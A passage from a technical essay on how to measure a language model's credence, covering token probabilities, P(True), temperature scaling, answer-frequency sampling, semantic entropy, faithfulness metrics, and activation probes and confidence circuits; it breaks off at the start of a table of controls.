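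This explains why a base model's probabilities might be calibrated, but not why they would be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally lack beliefs, because the function of their internal states is to match the training text, whether or not it is true. They think fine-tuning for truthfulness can give a model beliefs. If they are right, the models with the best-calibrated probabilities are the least likely to have credences, and the training that makes credences more likely may distort the probabilities.

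### Long answers and P(True)

Open-ended questions add another difficulty because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might put 0.50 on "Paris", 0.30 on "It's Paris" and 0.15 on "The capital of France is Paris". No single string has a probability above 0.50, but the model answers Paris at least 95% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning, in practice by estimating the total from samples.

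The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the string grows. If each of 50 words has a probability of 0.8, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.000014, even if all the uncertainty is about phrasing rather than facts. If the effect of phrasing were removed, a single probability would still cover every claim in the passage. A model with a credence of 0.95 in each of ten independent claims should have a credence of only about 0.60 that all ten are true.

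Some methods try to remove the effect of wording on the probability. Claim-conditioned probability groups the likely alternatives to each token by whether they support or contradict what the model wrote, then multiplies the results across tokens. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that this method's scores still fell towards zero on long answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

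Averaging avoids the shrinking product, but the resulting score can still depend on length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examined a popular score that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. Across 16 reasoning chains for each of 500 mathematics problems, all from one small model, the score mostly measured chain length. Confidence drifts slowly as a model writes, and in a longer text it has more chances to reach a low point.

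*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids the wording problem with a measure called *P(True)*. The model first answers a question in its own words. The evaluator then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The measure comes from a choice between two fixed labels, however long the original answer was.

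"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and code. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, calibration was much better, and the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they may have taught the model how often such answers are right while revealing little about what it already believed.

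Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. But if "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the five, the model has information about how often it gives that answer. P(True) in this form is therefore not independent of answer frequency, so agreement between the two is not confirmation by separate methods.

### Temperature scaling

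A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a constant, *T*, before the conversion. The evaluator chooses the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes on questions with known answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing in 2017 that this simple step could correct the poor calibration of modern neural networks.

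With two options, scaling raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. At *T* = 2.5 they become about 3.2 to 1, and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.76. Kadavath and colleagues applied *T* = 2.5 to a model trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. This adjustment largely corrected the model's calibration on three evaluations.

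Scaling helps a user who wants reliable probabilities, but it can make an honest report look dishonest. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95, states 95% and is right 76% of the time. Its unscaled token probability is also 0.95, so the evaluator correctly finds an honest report and a credence error of 0.19. After scaling, the measured probability is 0.76, and the evaluator attributes the same 0.19 to misreporting. This happens because the scaling constant was fitted to accuracy, which removes the credence error from the measure.

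Scaling still has some support. A single constant worked on all three of Kadavath and colleagues' evaluations, which suggests that the feedback training had sharpened the model's probabilities by a roughly uniform factor. Dividing by 2.5 might then undo a distortion and recover the original credences. But training that made the model genuinely overconfident could have produced the same probabilities. Fitting the constant to the base model's probabilities would at least keep the answer key out of the measure. These concerns also apply to studies that use scaled probabilities as a model's confidence, such as Kumaran and colleagues' work on abstention.

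### What post-training does to the probabilities

Newer evidence suggests that a constant often can't correct the probabilities. Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 models from five providers on multiple-choice questions, reading the probabilities of the labels A to D. Many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one label for almost every question, whether or not the answer was right. P(True) failed for the same reason, as many models gave it values near 1.0 that had no meaningful relation to correctness.

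Temperature scaling works only if the model still gives higher probabilities to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model gives its choice a probability of 0.999 on every two-option question. Scaling with a *T* of 5 lowers each probability to 0.80. If the model is right 80% of the time, its expected calibration error is then zero, but the probabilities still don't distinguish an answer it is sure of from a guess. Kadavath and colleagues warned in 2022 that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that scaling couldn't fix.

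Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception to this collapse in Müller and colleagues' tests, and the type of training seems to matter more than the underlying network. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model, using samples grouped by meaning. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third version trained further with *direct preference optimisation*, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. Unlike preference training, the text prediction used to train the first two versions rewards accurate probabilities. An evaluator therefore has to plot the distribution of each model's probabilities before relying on them.

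### When the model has already written its conclusion

Token probabilities are also harder to read as credence when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written that the blood results show kidney disease, it is likely to give "yes" a high probability when asked whether the patient has the disease, however weak its argument was. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, asking them either to answer directly or to reason first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more when the choice was wrong.

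Better answers could explain part of the increase, so Fu and colleagues also examined just the questions where a model chose the same option both ways. Accuracy on these questions could not change, yet expected calibration error rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. The higher probabilities might still be real credences, since people also become more confident in an answer after explaining it. The token probability alone can't show whether the model's credence has risen or the model is only continuing its own text.

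*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* traced this process through the reasoning of newer models. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability of its answer. In gpt-oss-20b, on competition mathematics, the largest jump in probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After this jump, the model often expressed doubt or rechecked its answer, but the probability barely changed. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in this later text, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they removed the later text and altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. The study included only cases in which reasoning had raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so the jumps may be less abrupt in other cases.

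An evaluator could use the same method to measure the model's credence before it settles on a conclusion. Interim answers that gpt-oss-20b later abandoned had an average probability of only 0.69. But the model's credence when interrupted partway through may differ from its credence when it states its confidence.

Not every reasoning model ends with near-certainty. Müller and colleagues found that the final label probabilities concentrated on one option in gpt-oss and Magistral but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They suggest that gpt-oss and Magistral settle on an option early, while the other two keep comparing alternatives. This explanation fits poorly with *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which found that gpt-oss-20b settled later than Gemma, although the two studies used mostly different questions. Müller and colleagues consider differences in training the most likely cause,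 but they had no access to the training details that could confirm it.

### Getting access to the probabilities

Anyone running an open-weight model can read the full distribution. Users of commercial models depend on what the developer's interface returns, usually as log probabilities, or "logprobs". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models, lists the logprobs field as always empty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* states that the available settings vary by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

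According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI had withheld log probabilities for its reasoning models since o1-preview. But users in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, obtained them from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. One user could get five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 returned an error if asked for more than one. A January 2026 forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of log probabilities came back empty when the user required the answer in a fixed data format.

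Partial access to token probabilities may not be enough. In the kidney example, an evaluator who sees only that the model wrote "Yes" with a probability of 0.42 can't tell whether the other 0.58 belongs to "yes" or to "No". A probability obtained with reasoning switched off is also a poor check on the confidence the model states after reasoning, because the reasoning may have changed its credence.

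If the interface returns no probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them by asking for a one-word answer many times at temperature 1. When the probability of "yes" is 0.7, the share of "yes" in a hundred answers will usually fall between about 0.6 and 0.8.

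## Reading credence from how often an answer recurs

Repeated sampling also works for open-ended questions. The evaluator asks a question *N* times, each time in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers, then groups answers that mean the same thing. The size of a group divided by *N* is the *answer frequency*. In Keeling and Street's illustration, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials would get a credence of about 0.95. If it named Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its credence in Fincher would be about 0.40.

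### Which answers count as the same

According to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers began grouping answers by meaning because comparing only the wording would treat "1961" and "August 4, 1961" as disagreement about when Barack Obama was born. A common rule is two-way entailment. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, an answer joins a group only if a classifier finds that it and the group's representative answer entail each other.

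This rule separates answers that differ only in detail. If a model says ten times that Obama was born in Honolulu and ten times that he was born in Hawaii, each answer gets a frequency of 0.5, because being born in Hawaii doesn't entail being born in Honolulu. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, consider the rule too strict, since models often add detail to their answers. They instead measure confidence in an answer as 1 minus the share of resampled answers that contradict it, which gives 1.0 for both Honolulu and Hawaii.

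That is reasonable for Hawaii, which all twenty answers support. It is too generous for Honolulu, because half the answers did not name a city, and the evaluator knows only that the figure is between 0.5 and 1. Counting contradictions also treats a refusal as agreement. The study used a second language model to judge whether two answers conflict, and instructed it to record a refusal as "no contradiction". A model that answered "1961" ten times and declined ten times could therefore get a confidence of 1.0.

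*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to check whether each resampled answer supported the claim. Under this rule, a detail that a model mentions once and omits from twenty further answers scores at most 0.5, compared with 1.0 under the contradiction rule. It is safer to count separately the answers that affirm the proposition, deny it or do neither, and to report all three counts.

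### Semantic entropy

Answer frequency describes one answer. *Semantic entropy*, defined in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*, and the sum runs over all the meanings. The original method estimates *p*(*c*) by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to the sampled strings with that meaning. A simpler version, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy, uses the share of sampled answers with that meaning, so the evaluator needs only the text.

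If ten answers split by meaning into groups of six, three and one, the entropy with natural logarithms is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and an even split over three meanings would give 1.10.

Low entropy suggests high confidence in a single answer, according to *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), but entropy is not a credence in any particular answer. When ten answers split 6/4, the entropy is 0.67, and when they split 6/1/1/1/1, it is 1.23, although the most common answer has a frequency of 0.6 in both cases. To check a model's stated 60% confidence in an answer, an evaluator should use that answer's frequency.

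### How many samples to draw

If a model gives an answer with probability *p*, the standard error of that answer's frequency across *N* independent samples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For 20 samples and a probability of 0.8, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 0.09, so the observed frequency will usually fall between about 0.6 and 1. If the model states 90% confidence and the evaluator measures a frequency of 0.8, the difference is barely more than one standard error, which is no evidence of misreporting.

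Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. If an answer's true share is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.045 with 80 samples and 0.02 with 400. Unanimous samples also leave some doubt, since an answer with a true share of 0.86 will appear twenty times in a row about 5% of the time.

The MetaFaith study used 20 samples per question, citing earlier work in which more samples improved the estimates only slightly. That may be enough to compare averages over a thousand questions, but it is too few to judge one statement. Sampling noise also biases upward any score that averages the absolute gap between stated confidence and answer frequency. If the true frequency of a model's answer is 0.8 on every question and the model always states 80% confidence, the average gap measured with 20 samples will be about 0.07, even though the true gap is zero.

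### Temperature and truncation

The evaluator's choice of temperature changes how often each answer recurs, as the earlier 70/30 example showed. For one-token answers, the effect on the leading answer also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers.

| Shares at temperature 1 | Leading share at 0.5 | Leading share at 1 | Leading share at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
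| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

For longer answers, temperature acts at every token, so the evaluator can't correct the frequencies afterwards just by rescaling the odds.

Truncated sampling also distorts how often answers recur. *Top-p* sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. In the two-answer case, a threshold of 0.5 removes the second answer, so the model gives the first every time. A threshold of 1 removes nothing. With a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, it gives the undistorted sampling that Keeling and Street accept.

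The MetaFaith study set the temperature to 1 but obtained its resampled answers by *beam search*, which keeps a set of high-probability strings instead of drawing each answer independently. If a model gives one wording of the right date a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest over many wrong dates, the right date's share of the strings that beam search keeps could be far below 0.9. The standard error formula also doesn't apply to these strings, because it assumes independent draws.

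Keeling and Street object that nobody has explained why a frequency should equal a credence, and this objection applies even when sampling is undistorted. They allow that a person's credence may dispose them to report figures close to it. This gives some support to asking a model for its confidence many times and seeing where the reports cluster, but less support to counting how often it gives each answer. A person who is 60% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, asked ten times who did, will probably say Fincher ten times, not six. Training a model to give correct answers similarly rewards it for repeating its best guess.

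### Whether a stable answer is a confident one

A model's answers can vary even when it is certain of the facts. If asked when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, a model might give the date of the American edition of the book (1998) half the time and the date of the film (2001) the other half. An evaluator would measure a frequency of 0.5 for each answer, even if the model was certain of both dates.

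Answers seldom reveal that they vary because the question is ambiguous. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or noted the gap. A better check is to sample separately under each reading, as *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* does with different clarifications of a question. If the model always answers 1998 for the book and 2001 for the film, the variation came from the question's ambiguity.

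Yona and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude ambiguous questions, partly with rules of thumb that they admit may be imperfect. One of their published examples is the question of who produced "Right Now", to which a model replied that several songs and projects have that title.

The opposite error, mistaking a stable answer for a confident one, is harder to detect. A model might have a credence of 0.4 that an event happened in 1961 and 0.1 for each of six other years. If it always gives its best guess, it will answer 1961 with a frequency of 1.0. Adding "I'm only guessing" doesn't change the count, because the evaluator groups answers by the year they assert. The hedge may be honest, but the evaluator would conclude that the model was understating its confidence.

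Frequency can also mislead when a model repeats a misconception. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy forums and is very confident of it. A frequency of 1.0 would measure that model's credence correctly, and the error would be in the credence itself. Another model might repeat the same falsehood only because it is the usual reply to that question in the training text. Both would give the false answer in 20 out of 20 trials, so we would need further evidence to tell them apart.

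Semantic entropy doesn't help here. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes an alternative, warns that entropy fails in some cases. The formula it examines rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to add up to 1, so the entropy is zero whenever all the samples share a meaning, even if the model gave those particular strings little probability. Stable answers are even less informative when post-training has concentrated the model's probability on one answer.

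Yona and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on hallucinations, offer the best defence of answer frequency as a measure of credence. They say "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. The statement can then be tested without an answer key, and a user learns something about what the model is disposed to assert. An interpretationist could count that disposition as part of believing the answer.

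The defence defines a useful quantity but doesn't establish that the quantity is credence, since the model that always guessed 1961 was disposed to assert something that was probably false by its own credence. So when a clear question is sampled at a temperature of 1, conflicting answers are better evidence of doubt than identical answers are of confidence.

### Scoring words against answer frequency

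Despite these doubts, researchers usually follow the 2024 study in using answer frequency to test whether a model's wording is faithful to its confidence. The study's *decisiveness* score is the probability a reader would assign to a claim from the model's wording alone, and its confidence score comes from 20 resampled answers. As in the score described earlier, *faithfulness* is 1 minus the average absolute gap between the two.

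For example, a response might state flatly that Obama is a politician and add that he was "probably" born in 1961. If these two claims have decisiveness scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and confidence scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the gaps are 0 and 0.3, and the faithfulness is 0.85.

A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that always sounds certain and happens to face easy questions. The study therefore sorts responses into ten equal bands by confidence, averages the faithfulness scores within each band, and then averages the ten results. This metric is called *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1.

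The researchers tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, every score fell between 0.52 and 0.57, because the models didn't hedge at all. Prompting the models to hedge raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4.

The study treats 0.5 as the baseline, but a model could score much higher even if how sure it sounded had no relation to its confidence. If it sounded half sure of everything and its confidence levels were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two would be 0.25. Its score would then be 0.75, which is higher than any score in the study. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more. The study's direct comparison of decisiveness with confidence is more informative, and it found only a weak correlation.

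MetaFaith extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, with up to 1,000 questions from each. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the models were not asked to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. Liu and colleagues then wrote system prompts telling the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, and added examples of hedging. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure, this raised cMFG from 0.57 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-Mini and from 0.53 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B.

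Most of that gain didn't depend on telling the models about their self-awareness, since prompts with only the hedging advice brought both models to 0.69. People preferred the MetaFaith responses 83% of the time over responses to a simple request for hedging, but a preference for the wording doesn't show that the hedges matched the answer frequencies.

Two studies from June 2026 use a revised metric, cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model shows. This avoids unstable results from confidence bands that contain few answers, but it also lets a model score higher by hedging the same amount every time. If all of a model's answer frequencies lay between 0.6 and 1, sounding 80% sure every time would score about 0.90.

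*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports cMFG* scores of 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with MetaFaith prompts. Small models that Liu and colleagues trained to state their answer frequency scored at least 0.80. On PopQA, the trained models did about equally well at low, middling and high frequencies, which a model that always hedged to the same degree could not do.

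Reasoning models need a different sampling method, because two runs on the same problem may share no steps to compare. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt and the reasoning up to a given step, draw ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and count how many agree with the original step. They do this for at most 20 steps per run. Average cMFG* was 0.66 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.67 for QwQ-32B, and MetaFaith's best type of prompt made almost no difference. Across the study, the rank correlation between how decisive a run sounded and how often its steps recurred was only 0.10. The correlation may be weak partly because a model can be sure of its conclusion and still have several good ways to take the next step.

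All of these scores depend on how human readers understand hedges, but a model might use "perhaps" consistently in its own way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets by calculating the average answer frequency behind each hedge. Within a dataset, these averages predicted the answer frequencies behind new sentences with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

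Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but largely because unhedged sentences usually ranked highest. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator who wants to turn a model's "probably" into a number should therefore estimate that number from questions like the ones being evaluated.

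## Reading credence from internal activations

Token probabilities and answer frequencies both describe a model's output, so a model that always gives its best guess can look certain by either measure. An evaluator with access to the model's internals may find signs of doubt in its *activations*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations are the lists of numbers, usually a few thousand long, that each layer computes for every token.

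A *linear probe* turns one such list into an estimate. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the estimate is a probability, another function maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the two activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, and the constant is 0.1, the total is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, which becomes a probability of 0.69. The weights define a *direction* in the space of possible activations, and the estimate is higher the further the activations lie along it.

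To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on thousands of questions, saves the activations from a given layer and token, and labels each example, such as 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A program then adjusts the probe's weights until its estimates fit the labels, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher uses a second set of questions to choose the best layer and a third to test the finished probe. The sets must not share questions, or the probe could score well by recognising ones it was trained on. The finished probe can make an estimate for a new question from the activations alone, without a label.

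The choice of token also affects what a probe can estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, so its probe could estimate only how likely the model was to succeed. A probe that reads activations after the answer can assess that particular answer.

### What the training label determines

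Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 that a bridge opened in 1961. It answers 1961 in all twenty samples and states 70% confidence, but the bridge opened in 1963. A researcher could label this example in three ways.

| Training label | Value here | What a perfect probe would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | The chance that an answer like this is right |
| Answer frequency | 1.0 | How often the model would repeat the answer |
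| Stated confidence | 0.7 | The figure the model will state |

None of the labels is 0.4. Nobody can train a probe on credence directly, because that would require already knowing the model's credences.

Researchers usually train a probe to predict whether the model's answers are correct, with log loss as the penalty. The loss is −log *p* when the answer is right and −log(1 − *p*) when it is wrong, where *p* is the probe's estimate. This is a proper scoring rule, so training moves the estimates towards the actual rate of correct answers. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the best probe will give the group an average reading of 0.6. A model that honestly states 90% confidence will then appear to be overstating its credence.

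Researchers can reduce this problem by training only on facts that the model surely knows, where truth and belief should agree. But the model's credence in nearly every training example would then be close to 0 or 1, so researchers would have no basis for interpreting a reading of 0.7.

A probe can be trained to predict answer frequency without an answer key, and it could replace twenty samples with one reading. It would also inherit the faults of answer frequency, including a reading near 1.0 for the guess about the bridge. Miao and Ungar also sampled each question repeatedly, 50 times, but their label was the share of answers that were correct. If a model gives the right year 10 times and the same wrong year 40 times, its accuracy is 0.2, while its most common answer has a frequency of 0.8.

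A probe trained on a model's stated confidence predicts the figure the model will output. If the model always overstates its confidence, the probe will predict the overstated figure, so agreement between the probe and the stated confidence is not evidence of honesty. Such a probe is more useful for finding where and how the model produces its reports.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

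Miao and Ungar trained separate probes to predict accuracy and stated confidence, using three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to answer, and another asked it only to rate its chance of answering correctly. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with how often the model was right. On test questions, the accuracy probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the stated-confidence probes explained up to 85% of the variance in the ratings.

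The two directions were almost perpendicular. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The two quantities could still be related. If two activations always rise and fall together, probes that each read one of them have perpendicular directions but perfectly correlated readings.

Miao and Ungar found ten directions in the activations that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. They then deleted one set and retrained the probe for the other quantity. The stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the stated-confidence directions. When they deleted a quantity's own directions, its probe lost almost all of its explanatory power. So in this model, most of the information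 that predicts accuracy is separate from the information that predicts stated confidence.

They conclude that the models have the information needed for calibrated reports but fail to put it into words. If so, the accuracy probe measures the model's credence, and the model's statements misreport it. But the result also fits a model that never uses this information as a reason for doubt. *Use* is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief, so the less a model's reports depend on the accuracy direction, the more an evaluator needs to find some other behaviour that depends on it.

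The relation between confidence and accuracy also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar found a direction for each by comparing the average activations for high and low values. The two directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. That explanation is doubtful, because the prompt asked for the rating first and the activations were taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should use the same prompt for the probe as for the statement under test.

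It is also unclear whether the separation holds in larger models. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models' stated probabilities were better measures of an inferred belief, so the gap between internal information and report may be smaller in those models.

### Calibrated readings from a forecasting model

Sarfati and colleagues trained correctness probes on EF-8B, a smaller relative of the EF-32B forecaster. The probe they chose combined activations from the whole prompt and reasoning, and measured how features varied together across tokens. On 302 test questions with ten runs each, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was about 93%, and 44% of the time when it was about 75%.

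But the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for stated confidence. Its advantage was in the level of its estimates, which it had learned from the answer key. An evaluator with the same key could also improve calibration without using the activations, by replacing every stated 93% with 70% and every 75% with 44%. Sarfati and colleagues describe EF-8B's overconfidence as mainly a failure to report what it knows. Their calibration result is consistent with that account, but equally consistent with the model believing its forecasts and being honestly overconfident.

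Results from two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are stronger evidence that activations contain information missing from the models' stated confidence. The probes had AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for stated confidence. Rescaling the stated confidence values could not close these gaps, because AUROC depends only on the order of the values.

Part of the probe's advantage might have come from cases where the model revealed its answer by writing a draft answer or a probability in its reasoning. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these cases, the probe for GLM-4.5-Air was still ahead by 0.110. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead fell to 0.055, with a 95% interval that just included zero.

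In a test on mathematics, the method that ranked answers best was also not the best calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on one set of problems and tested them on competition problems, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, but the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error (0.125 against 0.143) once it was rescaled using known answers. A fair comparison requires this rescaling because the probe was also trained on known answers.

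### How a model produces its stated confidence

A model might assess its answer only when someone asks how sure it is, or it might do so earlier and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions and no written reasoning. They focused on the line break right after the answer. The request for a confidence rating came later in the text, and a model can't read ahead, so nothing it computed at the line break could be a response to that request.

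They first used *steering*, which adds a direction to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Adding a high-confidence direction at the line break raised the rating the model later gave, and a low-confidence direction lowered it. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

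Next, they copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Moving activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had much less effect, so the activations stored information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

A final experiment blocked the flow of information between tokens. Blocking information from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking information from the line break to the colon changed about 21%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model mostly computes its confidence as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when asked, though other routes may contribute.

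Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%, so the stored information was not simply a copy of those probabilities. A realist looking for credence would find this promising, because the model forms the state without being asked and the state helps cause the report. But the state might also be a report prepared in advance. If training had taught the model to exaggerate its confidence, a probe at the line break could pick up a figure that was already inflated.

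Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions, then asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, they edited the conversation so that it appeared to have given the correct answer. In some cases this sharply lowered the model's confidence, and the researchers searched those cases for the connections responsible.

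A model's preference for high ratings was measured as its average score for high ratings (70 to 99) minus its average score for low ones (0 to 30). Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of this preference. Within each model, most of the important components were the same across three sets of questions.

This *circuit*, or group of connected components, seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model itself gave. It did not respond to whether an answer was correct. In one example, a model had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. In place of "architect", the researchers tried the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an irrelevant one ("board game"). Across the cases tested in one model, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 with the correct answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with an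 irrelevant one.

Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the model's reports do not match its uncertainty about the facts. Only about three of the ten most important components in the confidence circuit were also among the ten most important for retrieving the answer. But "inflated" here means higher than the model's accuracy. If the circuit makes the model believe its answers too readily, the error is in the model's credence and the report is still honest. To establish a reporting error, the researchers would have to show that the circuit changes the stated figure without changing the model's other confidence-dependent behaviour.

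Weakening the circuit in Llama 3.2 3B reduced expected calibration error from 0.570 to 0.020 on a set of questions about often obscure subjects. A standard method that rescales the model's stated confidence using known answers reduced it to 0.008. Good calibration after an intervention therefore doesn't show that the intervention uncovered the model's real credence, because lowering every stated confidence will improve calibration in almost any model that is badly overconfident.

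Kumaran and colleagues describe a model evaluating how well its answer fits the question, which seems to conflict with the circuit Zhao and colleagues found, which ignores correctness. But the studies used models of very different sizes, and Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, they found another circuit that shared none of the first one's ten most important components. A model could both assess its answers with some accuracy and have a separate tendency to favour them.

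### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to supervised probes is that they may learn about the world from their labels. Suppose a model is certain of its answers about minor nineteenth-century politicians but gets only 30% of them right. Its activations must represent the subject of a question for it to answer at all. A correctness probe can therefore detect the subject and learn from its labels that answers on it are usually wrong. It would then give those answers a reading of 0.3, even though the model is certain of them.

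In the forecasting results, much of what the chosen probe detects may be how hard the question is, which the model might represent without lowering its confidence. Probes that read only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the chosen probe's, even though the chosen probe also read the reasoning. A prompt-only probe gives the same reading to all ten runs on a question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones among those runs.

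A probe can also find information that the model has but doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and stated confidence at the token after the line break, where steering had no effect.

Researchers have several controls for these problems.

| Control | Method | Result that counts against the probe |
|---|---|---|
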